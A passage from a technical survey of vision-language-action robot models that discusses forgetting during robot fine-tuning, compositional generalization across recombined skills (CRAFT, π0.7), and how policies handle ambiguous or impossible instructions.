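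At the same time, the action expert learns to generate continuous movements by flow matching, but, as in π0.7, its gradients don't reach the backbone. With $\theta_e$ for the expert's weights and $y_j$ for the words and action tokens that the backbone must predict, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log p_{\theta_b}(y_j \mid y_{<j}, v, l) + \big\lVert u_{\theta_e}\big(A^\tau, \tau, \mathrm{sg}[h]\big) - (A-\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

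The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ passes $h$ to the expert unchanged but treats it as a constant during backpropagation. The second term therefore trains only the expert. An attention mask prevents the expert from reading the action tokens, because they encode the movement it has to predict. At run time, the robot uses only the expert's output.

The third part is web data, such as image captions, questions about pictures and the locations of named objects. This data keeps training the backbone on what it learned in pretraining.

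Stopping the gradients alone wouldn't work. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) explains that the backbone would then learn nothing from the robot data, and the expert would have to work with representations that aren't suited to control.

Driess and colleagues tested each part on real robots. In one task, an arm in an unfamiliar setting had to open a drawer, put the right items in it and close it. Letting the expert's gradients reach the backbone made the robot worse at following instructions. The insulated model also completed more of the task than one trained on both kinds of action without the stop-gradient (p = 0.049). On shirt folding, these two models did not differ significantly. Each policy had only ten trials per task.

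Web data can partly replace the stop-gradient. A model trained with web data but without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well on a table-clearing task. The web data mattered most for objects that the robot data didn't contain.

Results from two other designs in these tests support the idea that new weights cause the damage. One design generates continuous actions with the backbone's own weights and adds very few new ones. The other, π0-FAST, outputs only tokens and has no action expert. Both followed instructions better than π0, although π0-FAST took twice as long as the insulated model to clear a table. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance.

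These experiments measured the robots' behavior, which is only indirect evidence of the backbone's knowledge. π0.5, which was trained with an earlier version of the recipe that also included web data, scored only 10.0 on TextVQA in Hancock and colleagues' tests. A model can evidently follow robot instructions fairly well after losing much of its ability to answer questions. The insulated model also still fails to follow some instructions. Driess and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data, which insulation does not address.

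### Describing movements in words

Hancock and colleagues protect the backbone by having it output actions as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters." The original VLM assigns very low probability to action tokens like OpenVLA's, so training it to output them has to change it a great deal.

Because the new task is closer to the old one, they can train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction:

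$$W' = W + PQ$$

$P$ is tall and narrow, and $Q$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns and $P$ has 16 columns, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

To create the training data, Gemini 2.5 divided robot recordings into steps and described each one in words. The resulting model, built on the 12-billion-parameter VLM Gemma 3, writes a subtask $\hat{l}$, a rough plan $m$ such as "move down and slightly forward", and then the movement $a$:

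$$p(a, m, \hat{l} \mid v, l) = p(\hat{l} \mid v, l)\;p(m \mid \hat{l}, v)\;p(a \mid m, \hat{l}, v)$$

It kept over 85% of Gemma's performance on the picture-question tests. Its TextVQA score, for example, fell only from 68.9 to 64.9.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second version on the same data, also using LoRA, but replaced the digits in each movement with Gemma's ten least likely tokens. It scored 64.2 on TextVQA, so LoRA seems to explain most of the retained knowledge. But the version that wrote ordinary numbers did better on a robot. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character, it succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, while the version with unusual tokens succeeded in 30%. The version with unusual tokens also struggled with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi.

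This is good evidence that a model can keep knowledge and still make little use of it when it acts, because the two versions had about the same knowledge and differed only in the form of their actions.

Describing movements in words has practical drawbacks. A typical cycle took 6.1 seconds, far too slow for smooth control. The robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, and it relied on a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge when each step was finished. OpenVLA still did better on simple tasks like those in its training data, probably because it had trained on many more demonstrations.

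*VLA-0* also keeps the VLM's vocabulary unchanged and outputs movements as integers separated by spaces. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to undo the forgetting by merging model weights, without further training.

### Training the action expert first

If a new action expert damages the backbone because it starts with random weights, another remedy is to train it before fully connecting it, as Xu and colleagues do in APT. They think that an untrained expert quickly learns the scene shortcut and that its gradients then spread the shortcut to the backbone.

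Like LangForce, APT uses Bayes' rule to separate what the scene suggests from what the instruction adds, but it turns the two parts into two stages of training. In the first stage, the action expert learns which movements suit a scene, without instructions, and the backbone stays frozen. In the second stage, the developers double the number of layers in the expert, add the instructions and train the whole model. Features from the VLM enter the expert through learned gates. If $h_i$ is the output of the expert's $i$-th layer and $\phi_i$ the corresponding VLM features, the next layer receives

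$$h_i + \sigma(w_i)\,\phi_i(v, l)$$

where $\sigma(w_i)$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the VLM's information gets through.

APT starts with a policy that can't use instructions, but it doesn't change the backbone during this stage, and the whole model trains with instructions afterwards. This differs from Fang and colleagues' experiment, in which randomly leaving out instructions made π0.5 worse.

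Xu and colleagues tested the two stages on simulated pick-and-place tasks with randomized layouts and viewpoints, so the robot had to use the instruction. The table shows success rates in percent for four versions of their model. They describe the frozen versions as using knowledge insulation, but they only stopped gradients from reaching the backbone. They didn't also train it on action tokens or web data, so it was in effect frozen.

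| Action expert pretrained | Backbone | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Trained | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| No | Frozen | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Yes | Frozen | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Yes | Trained | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Pretraining the expert improved all four scores, whether or not the backbone was frozen. Once the expert was pretrained, also training the backbone improved three of the four. So gradients from an action expert aren't always harmful, which supports the view that the expert's untrained state causes much of the damage. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm comes from the random weights or from the shortcut that Xu and colleagues suspect.

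APT's results on LIBERO-PRO are less convincing. Xu and colleagues report an average of 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5, but the error in the benchmark's code may explain most of that lead. In Chen and colleagues' corrected runs, π0.5 averaged about 26% on the same two kinds of change, though its training may have differed.

On a real robot arm, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with new objects, while π0.5 succeeded in 36. APT also uses a newer backbone, Qwen3-VL, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

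### Why not freeze the backbone?

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to freeze the backbone's weights and train only the action expert. When Driess and colleagues tried this, the robot scored 0% on shirt folding.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLM4VLA* that the vision encoder is the part of the VLM that most needs to change. They turned several VLMs into policies by adding the same small output network to each, then tested them on simulated tasks in SimplerEnv. Freezing only the vision encoder cut success from 48.0% to 24.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 55.3% to 13.3% for PaliGemma. Freezing the word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, made little difference.

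Having fewer weights to train doesn't explain why freezing the vision encoder hurts performance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a frozen vision encoder still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters but did much worse than the fully trained 3B model.

The vision encoder seems to need more than an adjustment to simulated images, because training it on real ones also raised success. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict action tokens from real robot images, then built a policy from it and kept the vision encoder frozen during policy training. If the encoder had also been frozen in the first step, the policy succeeded in 28.0% of trials, about the same as without that step. If the encoder had learned from the real images, success rose to 45.7%.

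The encoder therefore needed to learn something from real robot data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that features suited to answering questions lack the fine detail that control requires. This is plausible, since a model can detect that a bowl is on the table without locating its rim to within a centimeter. But the encoder may also have benefited from training on images of this particular robot and its surroundings, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

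Lack of spatial detail can't be the whole explanation either. In the same study, training VLMs to point at locations, judge distances or predict depth didn't produce better policies.

However, freezing doesn't always fail. *VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that SmolVLA, which keeps its VLM frozen, averages 88.8% on the standard LIBERO suites. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the frozen backbone worked well with a pretrained action expert. *$M^2$-VLA* (2026) also argues that a general VLM can serve as a robot's backbone without the usual fine-tuning on large robot datasets. Freezing probably works better when the action expert is capable and the task doesn't require very precise control.

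But freezing the backbone can reduce task success without improving generalization to new wording, as Gerigk and colleagues note, citing results from LIBERO-Para.

A VLM has to change to become a robot policy, but limited changes may be a better compromise. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs on questions about robot scenes before turning them into policies. Training with LoRA produced better policies than changing all the weights, and full training hurt the weakest VLMs most. The policies also depended on what the VLMs had already learned. With a flow- or diffusion-style action expert, starting without a pretrained VLM cut success from 91.8% to 68.6% on LIBERO-Long and from 51.7% to 30.1% on RoboCasa.

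### Does a better VLM make a better policy?

VLM4VLA found that stronger VLMs do not consistently make better robot policies. It tested nine VLMs with the same training data and the same small output network. On Calvin, a simulated benchmark in which the robot carries out up to five instructions in a row, VLMs that answered questions better also tended to make better policies. In SimplerEnv and LIBERO-Long, there was no clear relationship. KosMos-2, the smallest model at 1.7 billion parameters, had the highest success rate of the nine in SimplerEnv (60.4%) and the lowest score on Calvin. The largest, with about 31 billion parameters, reached 44.8% in SimplerEnv.

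The choice of tests may explain part of this. A policy can complete most LIBERO-Long tasks without instructions, so scores there depend little on the VLM's language skills. Calvin may depend more on language because the robot receives one instruction after another in the same scene.

Wu and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for stronger VLMs. On the Spatial suite of LIBERO-Plus, their policy scored 18.9% with PaliGemma, 53.7% with Qwen3-VL-2B and 64.8% with Qwen3-VL-4B. They suggest that their larger action network could make better use of a strong VLM than VLM4VLA's small one.

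Training time is another possible reason. Wu and colleagues trained each version for 10,000 steps, while VLM4VLA used 50,000 for SimplerEnv and LIBERO. Their policy with PaliGemma reached only 69.8% on the unchanged Spatial suite, but π0, which has the same backbone, scores 90% or more. The stronger VLMs may simply have learned the tasks faster.

Larger VLMs show no consistent advantage on real robots either. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three backbones within the same overall design. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only PaliGemma 2 had any success at folding shirts.

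Teaching a VLM more about robots before policy training also has mixed effects. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with a simple output network, training on planning questions raised success on LIBERO-Long by 2.8 points but lowered it in SimplerEnv by 8.0 points. Training on locating named objects helped most reliably. With the larger action expert, it improved results on all three benchmarks, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Training on all seven kinds of questions did worse than training on the best pair, which combined locating objects with questions about the robot's own hand and what it could reach.

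## Why do new combinations of familiar words fail?

A model can know what a bottle and a stove are and still fail the first time someone asks it to put the bottle on the stove. People manage such requests because language is compositional: the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and the way the sentence combines them. With $m$ for meaning,

$$m(\text{put } x \text{ on } y) = F\big(m(\text{put}),\, m(x),\, m(\text{on}),\, m(y)\big)$$

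The rule $F$ is the same for every $x$ and $y$, so someone who understands "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bottle on the rack" also understands "put the bottle on the stove". Compositional generalization is the corresponding ability to act successfully on new combinations of words and skills that the robot learned in other combinations.

Robots need to handle new combinations of familiar words because nobody can record every task. Ten verbs, 50 objects, four relations such as "on" and "behind", and 20 landmarks make $10 \times 50 \times 4 \times 20 = 40{,}000$ instructions. Demonstrating 500 of them covers 1.25%. Some of the 40,000 are nonsense, but one more verb adds another 4,000. At 50 demonstrations per task, as in LIBERO, the 500 tasks require 25,000 recordings and the full set would require two million. Yet 50 well-chosen tasks can include every word at least once, so a robot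 can be trained on the whole vocabulary after seeing only 0.125% of the instructions.

Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can generalize this way. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that nothing in the neural networks of the time guaranteed this ability. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018 with SCAN, a set of written commands that a network must translate into sequences of action symbols. Networks that had learned "walk twice" and "jump" almost always failed on "jump twice". SCAN's successor, gSCAN (2020), put the commands into a small grid world, where the right steps also depend on where objects are. Networks that had learned to walk south and to walk west failed when the target lay to the southwest.

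### Why movements don't combine as words do

In SCAN, "jump" always produces the same symbol. "Open" always means making the inside of something accessible, so the goal is easy to combine with a new object, but the movement depends on how the object works. A drawer needs a straight pull, a jar needs a twist while something holds it still, and an air fryer needs a pull on the handle of its basket. A policy trained on "open the drawer" and "put the jar on the shelf" has had both "open" and "jar" in its instructions, but it has never made the movement needed to open a jar.

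Each skill in a sequence must also end in a state from which the next can start. Xu and colleagues tested this on a real arm with a target so tightly surrounded that the robot had to push other objects aside before grasping it. In ten trials with an unfamiliar target and background, π0.5 cleared a space in eight, grasped the target in five and completed the task in three. It sometimes confused a grape with an eggplant, and sometimes kept pushing after the target was free. The policy trained with APT, their method of training the action expert first, completed the task in six.

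An earlier step can also depend on a later one. How a robot should pick up a knife depends on whether it will next cut bread or hand the knife to someone, so "pick up the knife" is not quite the same skill in both tasks.

Words such as "not", "both" and "until" cause a different difficulty because they change the whole task but don't name anything a camera could show. Let $G_{\text{cup}}$ be the set of final scenes with the cup on the plate, and $G_{\text{bowl}}$ the set with the bowl on the plate. "Put both on the plate" is satisfied by scenes in $G_{\text{cup}} \cap G_{\text{bowl}}$, and "put the bowl on the plate, but not the cup" by scenes in $G_{\text{bowl}} \setminus G_{\text{cup}}$. These two requests contain the same nouns, so a policy that mostly matches nouns would treat them alike. "Stir until the sugar dissolves" requires the robot to keep checking a condition while it moves,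 so a final scene doesn't fully describe the task.

Demonstrations are also a poor way to teach the word "not", because a recording of a robot leaving a cup alone looks the same whether or not anyone told it to avoid the cup.

### Failures that are half right

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na et al., 2026) measures how well released models recombine skills they can already perform. In six of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, the robot moves an object to a destination. The demonstrations for these tasks put the wine bottle on the rack or on top of the cabinet, and the bowl on the stove and elsewhere, but they never put the bottle on the stove. Before running any model, the researchers chose five of these missing pairs, leaving out any that looked infeasible or unusually difficult. They reused the demonstrated phrases for objects and destinations, so only the pairing was new.

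The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns show how often a model, when asked for a new pair, completed a demonstrated task that matched half of the request.

| Model | Demonstrated pairs | New pairs | Right object, wrong destination | Wrong object, right destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.4 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 |
| π0-FAST | 88.8 | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 |
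| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 |

In most of the remaining trials, the robot completed no task. It almost never completed a demonstrated task that had nothing in common with the request, so part of the instruction clearly affected what it did.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the scene shortcut, while allowing for other causes. This explanation fits π0.5's behavior fairly well. When told to put the bottle on the stove, it picked up the bottle and put it on the rack. Once the bottle is in the gripper, the picture resembles recordings that end at the rack or the cabinet. But the scene shortcut doesn't explain the behavior of π0, which tended to bring the wrong object to the right place. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so the picture doesn't explain why π0 would choose the bowl when asked for the bottle. More likely, the words "on the stove" triggered the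 one demonstrated task that ends there, which would be the instruction shortcut.

π0.5's 50.9% is also much better than its result on the Spatial suite, where Chen and colleagues changed only the destination and the robot went to the old one in all 30 trials. Every Spatial demonstration ends at the same plate, while the Goal demonstrations include several destinations in one scene. Some variety in the pairings seems to help with the missing ones, though not reliably. π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate in 88.0% of trials but managed at most 7.3% on each of the other four new pairs.

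### CRAFT

Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy, CRAFT, which trains a policy on new combinations without demonstrations of them. They define a skill as an operation and the object it applies to, such as "pick the red cube" or "place on the blue plate".

Suppose a recording shows the robot carrying a blue cube to a blue plate. CRAFT keeps the picture but changes the instruction to send the cube to the red plate. No recording contains the right movement for this picture and instruction. Other recordings show the robot placing a red cube on the red plate, so the skill has been demonstrated, but copying their movements wouldn't work because the arm starts from a different position.

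CRAFT gets around this by splitting what the action expert reads into two parts. A skill representation, computed from the picture and the instruction, should capture what the robot has to do now. A state representation, computed from the picture alone, should capture where things are. CRAFT takes the skill representation $\tilde z$ from the blue-cube picture with its changed instruction, and combines it with the state representation $s_r$ from a recording $r$ of the required skill. It then trains the combination to produce the movement in that recording, $A_r$:

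$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u_\theta(A_r^{\tau}, \tau, s_r, \tilde z) - (A_r - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

Minimizing this term changes only the skill representation, not the action expert's weights. The term falls only if the representation of "place on the red plate" works the same way whichever cube is in the gripper.

A changed instruction can also affect only a later step. If the robot is still reaching for the blue cube, a new destination shouldn't change the reach, so CRAFT keeps the recorded movement as the training target. Another loss term trains representations of the same skill to be interchangeable across recordings, and those of different skills to be distinguishable. A VLM marks where one skill ends and the next begins in each recording, but the robot doesn't need these labels at run time.

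Yang and colleagues built two simulated benchmarks to test CRAFT. In Pick-Place, the robot puts one of four colored cubes on one of four colored plates. The demonstrations cover only the four pairs with matching colors, leaving 12 for testing. Pick-Place-Press uses two colors and adds a button to press at the end. Its demonstrations cover only the all-red and all-blue tasks, leaving six combinations for testing. The table gives success rates in percent on the undemonstrated combinations. On the demonstrated ones, ordinary training and CRAFT both reached at least 94%.

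| Method | π0.5, two skills | π0, two skills | GR00T N1.7, two skills | π0.5, three skills | π0, three skills | GR00T N1.7, three skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Backbone trained with LoRA | 46.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual action guidance | 66.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 21.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Skills trained separately, run in sequence | 25.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
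| CRAFT | 84.2 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 40.7 | 31.9 |

Small errors that add up over several steps can't explain the collapse under ordinary training. If π0.5 performed each of three skills correctly 97% of the time, it would complete all three in about 91% of trials, but it did so in only 0.7%.

The LoRA result suggests that π0.5 had already learned something about recombining skills in pretraining, and that changing all its weights destroyed much of what it had learned. Combining LoRA with counterfactual action guidance, Fang and colleagues' method, recovered still more. Neither method helped π0 or GR00T N1.7 much.

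The policy fails even when separately trained skills are run in sequence, so the failure can't come from misreading a long instruction. The layout probably explains part of it. Each cube starts near the plate of its own color, so the demonstrations contain only short carries. Moving the red cube to the green plate means carrying it across the table, and "place on the green plate" was never demonstrated from that starting position. The red cube in the gripper is also still a cue for the red plate, where it went in the demonstrations.

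The color matching makes this test very hard and arguably unfair. In the demonstrations, the second color word never adds information to the first. The demonstrations fit "put the red cube on the red plate" and "do the red one" equally well, so the policy could learn that the two words are independent only from pretraining or extra supervision. LIBERO-Goal doesn't have this problem, but most models still failed there.

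CRAFT supplies that supervision, but in a way that limits what we can conclude from its scores. It builds its changed instructions from the combinations missing from the demonstrations, which are the same ones the benchmark tests, so the policy has already seen the test sentences in training, though not the movements. Holding some combinations back from this training as well would show whether the policy has learned to treat the words as independent. Text is easy to produce, so covering 40,000 instructions this way may be feasible. However, CRAFT also assumes that operations follow a fixed order and that later steps don't affect how the robot performs the current one, which works for cubes but would fail for the knife.

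The researchers chose each method's best training checkpoint using the same trials they report, which inflates the scores somewhat. They did the same for the baselines, and the differences are far too large for this inflation to matter much.

Both kinds of changed instruction were necessary. π0.5 succeeded in 14.7% of Pick-Place trials with only the instructions that alter the current step, and in 0.4% with only those that alter a later step. Even with both kinds, the improvement was uneven. π0.5 put the red cube on the green plate in 90.7% of trials, while GR00T N1.7 did so in 30.7%. On the three-skill benchmark, GR00T's successes came mostly from two of the six combinations. In both, the plate and the button had the same color, as in the demonstrations, and only the cube's color broke the demonstrated pattern.

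In the same kind of task on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 60 trials with undemonstrated pairs after ordinary training, and in 43 of 60 with CRAFT. With demonstrated pairs, each version succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

### Two requests in one prompt

Policies can also fail to combine whole tasks. Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 and their own policy on two real-world tasks: putting items from the table into a storage box and closing it, and putting a named object on a plate. Both policies succeeded in more than 80% of trials on each task alone.

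When the researchers gave the second request only after the first was finished, the policies performed about equally well. Rewording the requests, or swapping the objects between the tasks, made almost no difference. The researchers then put both requests into a single prompt, such as one to box a red tea bag, shut the box and then move a pepper to the blue plate. On this prompt, π0.5 failed all 20 trials, while the APT policy succeeded in 13.

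π0.5 typically kept doing the first task. It put the pepper into the box as well and then stopped. In 12 of its failures it carried out the wrong task or switched at the wrong time, and in the other eight it went for the wrong target. None of the failures came from clumsy movement. With one request at a time, a person decides when the first task is over. With a combined prompt, the policy has to work out from the picture which part of the text applies now, and its training prompts had never required that.

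The APT policy made similar mistakes, such as moving on to the plate without closing the box, but less often. Xu and colleagues conclude that APT better preserves the VLM's understanding of language, though the two policies also differ in their backbones and how they represent actions.

### π0.7 and the air fryer

The strongest evidence that robot models can recombine skills comes from π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai and colleagues report that it can scoop rice into a rice cooker, wipe headphones and spin a desk fan, although the company collected no data for these tasks. Success rates were typically between 60% and 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a new robot, while those on familiar tasks were often above 90%.

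In the best-known example, Ai and colleagues told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person coached it with a series of short instructions, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The company's earlier models did very poorly even with coaching. The robot got one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, placing it inside and closing the air fryer, so it could score fairly high without completing the task.

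The human coach does part of the composition by breaking the task into steps, putting them in order and deciding when each is finished. The robot still has to combine "open" with "air fryer" and find a movement that works, which is more than the earlier models could do. The researchers later used the coaching instructions to train a high-level policy that issues the steps itself. Across five tasks, it roughly matched the human coach without any new recordings of movements. But the policy had learned the order of the steps from examples of the same tasks. This makes the method an efficient way to teach a new task, but the result is not evidence that the model could have worked out the order on its own.

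Less famous tests in the same paper are better evidence of recombination. In the company's data, robots clearing a table always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, and π0.7 did much better at this than earlier models. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had only collected demonstrations of moving it from the fridge to the microwave. It succeeded only when given generated images of the desired result. Both tests are close to Yang and colleagues' missing pairs, because they combine familiar actions and objects in a way that contradicts the data.

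Varied training tasks seem important to π0.7's success. Removing the most diverse fifth of the robot data lowered its performance on new short tasks substantially more than removing a random fifth.

### How new was the air-fryer task?

Physical Intelligence searched the training data at length and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some recordings from DROID, a public dataset. The company says all of these were quite different from the test and concludes that the model combined pieces of what it had learned.

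The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID clip, an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The task is nearly the same with a sweet potato instead of the bottle. The clip shows a different robot in a different place, so π0.7 can't simply have replayed its movements, but it could have learned the order of the steps and that the drawer pulls out.

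Ai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say with certainty which tasks are new in a dataset this large, because a related skill may appear under another label or as part of another task. They argue that remixing familiar pieces is compositional generalization, and that the practical result is similar either way. That's true once the robot has cooked a potato, but the distinction matters for predicting whether it can use the next appliance. A model that needs one close example will fail on a machine that nobody recorded, while a model that can combine "pull", "handle" and "basket" might succeed. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup* that it's very hard to track down where the knowledge comes from, or where the model will succeed or fail.

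Success may also depend on how the instructions are worded. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that success with the air fryer rose from 5% without instructions to 95% with human guidance. According to BusinessGhana, the increase came after half an hour of rewording the instructions. If so, 95% is the success rate for the best wording the team could find. Such a search may succeed by finding a phrase close to the training data, as a policy that looks up familiar instructions would require.

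A newer example has the same difficulty. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes a robot running GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist, that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. Given a banana instead, it swept with the banana. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use either tool for this task. The dustpan result is impressive because the robot can't have been repeating the old sweeping movement, which wouldn't have worked. But the company's previous model was already trained on more than 500,000 hours of data, and a collection of that size may well include a person using a dustpan.

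For a clean test, the developers would have to choose some combinations before training and remove every recording of them, including videos of people and recordings from other robots. They would have to search the images as well as the labels, since a label may not mention the air fryer. They would also need to check that the model can perform each part of a combination separately, because otherwise a failure might only mean that it lacks a skill. Training a second model with the removed recordings included would show how much they matter. Removing related recordings in stages, first those with air fryers and then those with any pull-out basket, would show how similar an example the model needs to be trained on.

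The instructions would also have to be fixed in advance, preferably by people who hadn't seen the training data. The results should separate what the robot did alone from what it did with coaching. Yang and colleagues' benchmarks meet some of these conditions on a small scale, but they control only the demonstrations used for fine-tuning. π0.5's pretraining data may include many examples of red things being put on green things. For the largest models, only the developers have the data needed to run such a test. As Exame points out, robotics also lacks widely accepted benchmarks, and π0.7's performance on new tasks is compared with that of the company's own earlier models.

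## What happens when the instruction does not settle what to do?

Benchmarks usually give a robot instructions that have exactly one correct result. Household requests often have several possible results, or none:

- "Bring me the cup" has an unclear referent if there are two cups on the table.
- "Handle the box" leaves the action open. The speaker may want the robot to unpack it, move it or throw it away.
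- "Take the plate on the left" has an unclear frame of reference if the speaker is facing the robot, because the speaker's left is the robot's right.
- "Hurry" leaves out limits that most adults would take for granted, such as slowing down near a child.
- "Put the butter in the fridge" contains a false presupposition if there is no butter.

### The scene matters as much as the words

"Bring me the cup" is clear in a kitchen with one cup but ambiguous in a kitchen with several. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang et al., 2026) therefore treats ambiguity as a property of the instruction and the scene together. Its benchmark, Ambi3D, includes requests that only look ambiguous. "The chair by the window" is clear even in a room full of chairs if only one is by the window.

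*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi et al., 2026) formally defines unclear referents. In the notation used here, let $R(l, v)$ be the set of objects in the image $v$ that fit the instruction $l$. The instruction is clear if $|R(l, v)| = 1$ and ambiguous if $|R(l, v)| > 1$. The definition does not cover the case where no object fits, as with the missing butter.

If two identical clean glasses are on the counter, a robot asked for a glass can bring either, so counting the matching objects doesn't always show whether an instruction is ambiguous. Ding and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous only if the robot would have to either ask for clarification or make a hazardous guess. In their example, a surgeon asks for "the vial" from a tray that holds both a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anesthetic.

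### A policy that cannot ask

An ordinary VLA outputs only movements, so it has no way to ask a question. Its training doesn't encourage it to wait either. If an annotator writes "pick up the cup" for a recording that shows two cups, the policy learns by imitation to pick one up.

If the demonstrators took the left cup in half of the recordings where the instruction did not specify a cup, a policy that imitates them well will also take the left cup about half the time, whichever one the current speaker wants.

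The policy also chooses a cup again each time it computes a new action chunk. Suppose it computes three chunks before the gripper has moved clearly toward either cup. If the choices were independent and each cup equally likely, all three would agree only 25% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^3$), so the robot would usually switch cups at least once. Real choices are not independent, because a small movement to the left makes the next image look more like the recordings of reaches for the left cup. This tends to keep the policy on the same cup, but it could still switch while the gripper is midway between them.

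*RoboLab* includes a direct test of vaguer wording. Its main benchmark, RoboLab-120, has 120 simulated tasks, each with a vague, a default and a specific instruction for the same scene and goal. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials with the default wording and 15.3% with the vague one. (With the default wording, *ARC*, a 2026 method that trains policies on written reasons for each action, raised this to 45.3%.)

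RoboLab argues that a policy that understood the task would do equally well with any of the wordings, but this is true only if the vague wording still identifies the task. If it fits several outcomes and the benchmark accepts just one, a person who couldn't ask which was meant would sometimes fail too. The 12.7-point drop may therefore combine poor understanding with real ambiguity. Neither explains most of π0.5's failures, since the policy also failed 72% of trials with the default wording.

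### Absent objects and impossible requests

When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a LIBERO scene, the robot still reached for the dressing's usual place and closed its gripper on air. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this kind of failure much more widely. It kept LIBERO's scenes but rewrote the instructions so that no robot could carry them out. Each new instruction contradicted itself, named an absent object, described a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible.

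The benchmark has 1,413 such requests, and the researchers ran each from five starting arrangements. For six of the eight models, the table shows the percentage of runs that completed the original task. In every column except the first, a high score is bad, because the robot is carrying out a task the instruction no longer validly requests.

| Model | Valid request | Contradiction | Absent object | False relation | Impossible action |
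|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 53.0 | 68.0 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 40.1 | 49.4 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 20.8 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 93.8 | 76.8 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 50.0 |

Across all the invalid requests, π0.5 completed the original task 77.2% of the time. The scene shortcut probably explains much of this, since a policy that barely uses the instruction can't detect that the request is impossible.

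A low score isn't evidence of good judgment either. OpenVLA completed the original task in only 22.5% of these trials, but in LIBERO it depends heavily on its instructions, so a strange sentence may simply have disrupted it.

To see whether the robots had stopped attempting the task, Hou and colleagues compared pairs of trials from the same start in which the robot succeeded with the valid request but failed with the invalid one. For each pair, they divided how much closer the gripper came to the original object with the invalid request by how much closer it came with the valid one. If the gripper came 20 cm closer with the invalid request and 30 cm closer with the valid one, the ratio is 0.67. The average ratio was between 0.59 and 0.74 for all eight models. The robots also kept moving, and their movements were on average only 13% to 37% smaller than in the successful trials.

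This pattern has been called "failed persistence". The movement sizes are good evidence that the robots didn't refuse. The distances between the gripper and the original object are weaker evidence that the robots were still trying to reach it, because reaching for almost anything on a small table can bring the gripper closer to that object.

Telling the models to check the request first didn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues added a prompt that asked the models to hold back if they found a conflict. With π0-FAST, the prompt lowered completion of the original task by 20.8 points when the request was invalid, but by 38.8 points when it was valid. With OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. For these two models, the prompt mostly reduced task completion in general. The other models showed smaller or opposite changes.

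A more promising approach is to let the policy respond in words. Hsieh and colleagues (2025), cited by Hou and colleagues, trained a VLA to detect false premises and offer a clarification or correction before acting.

### Planners can decline, but often don't

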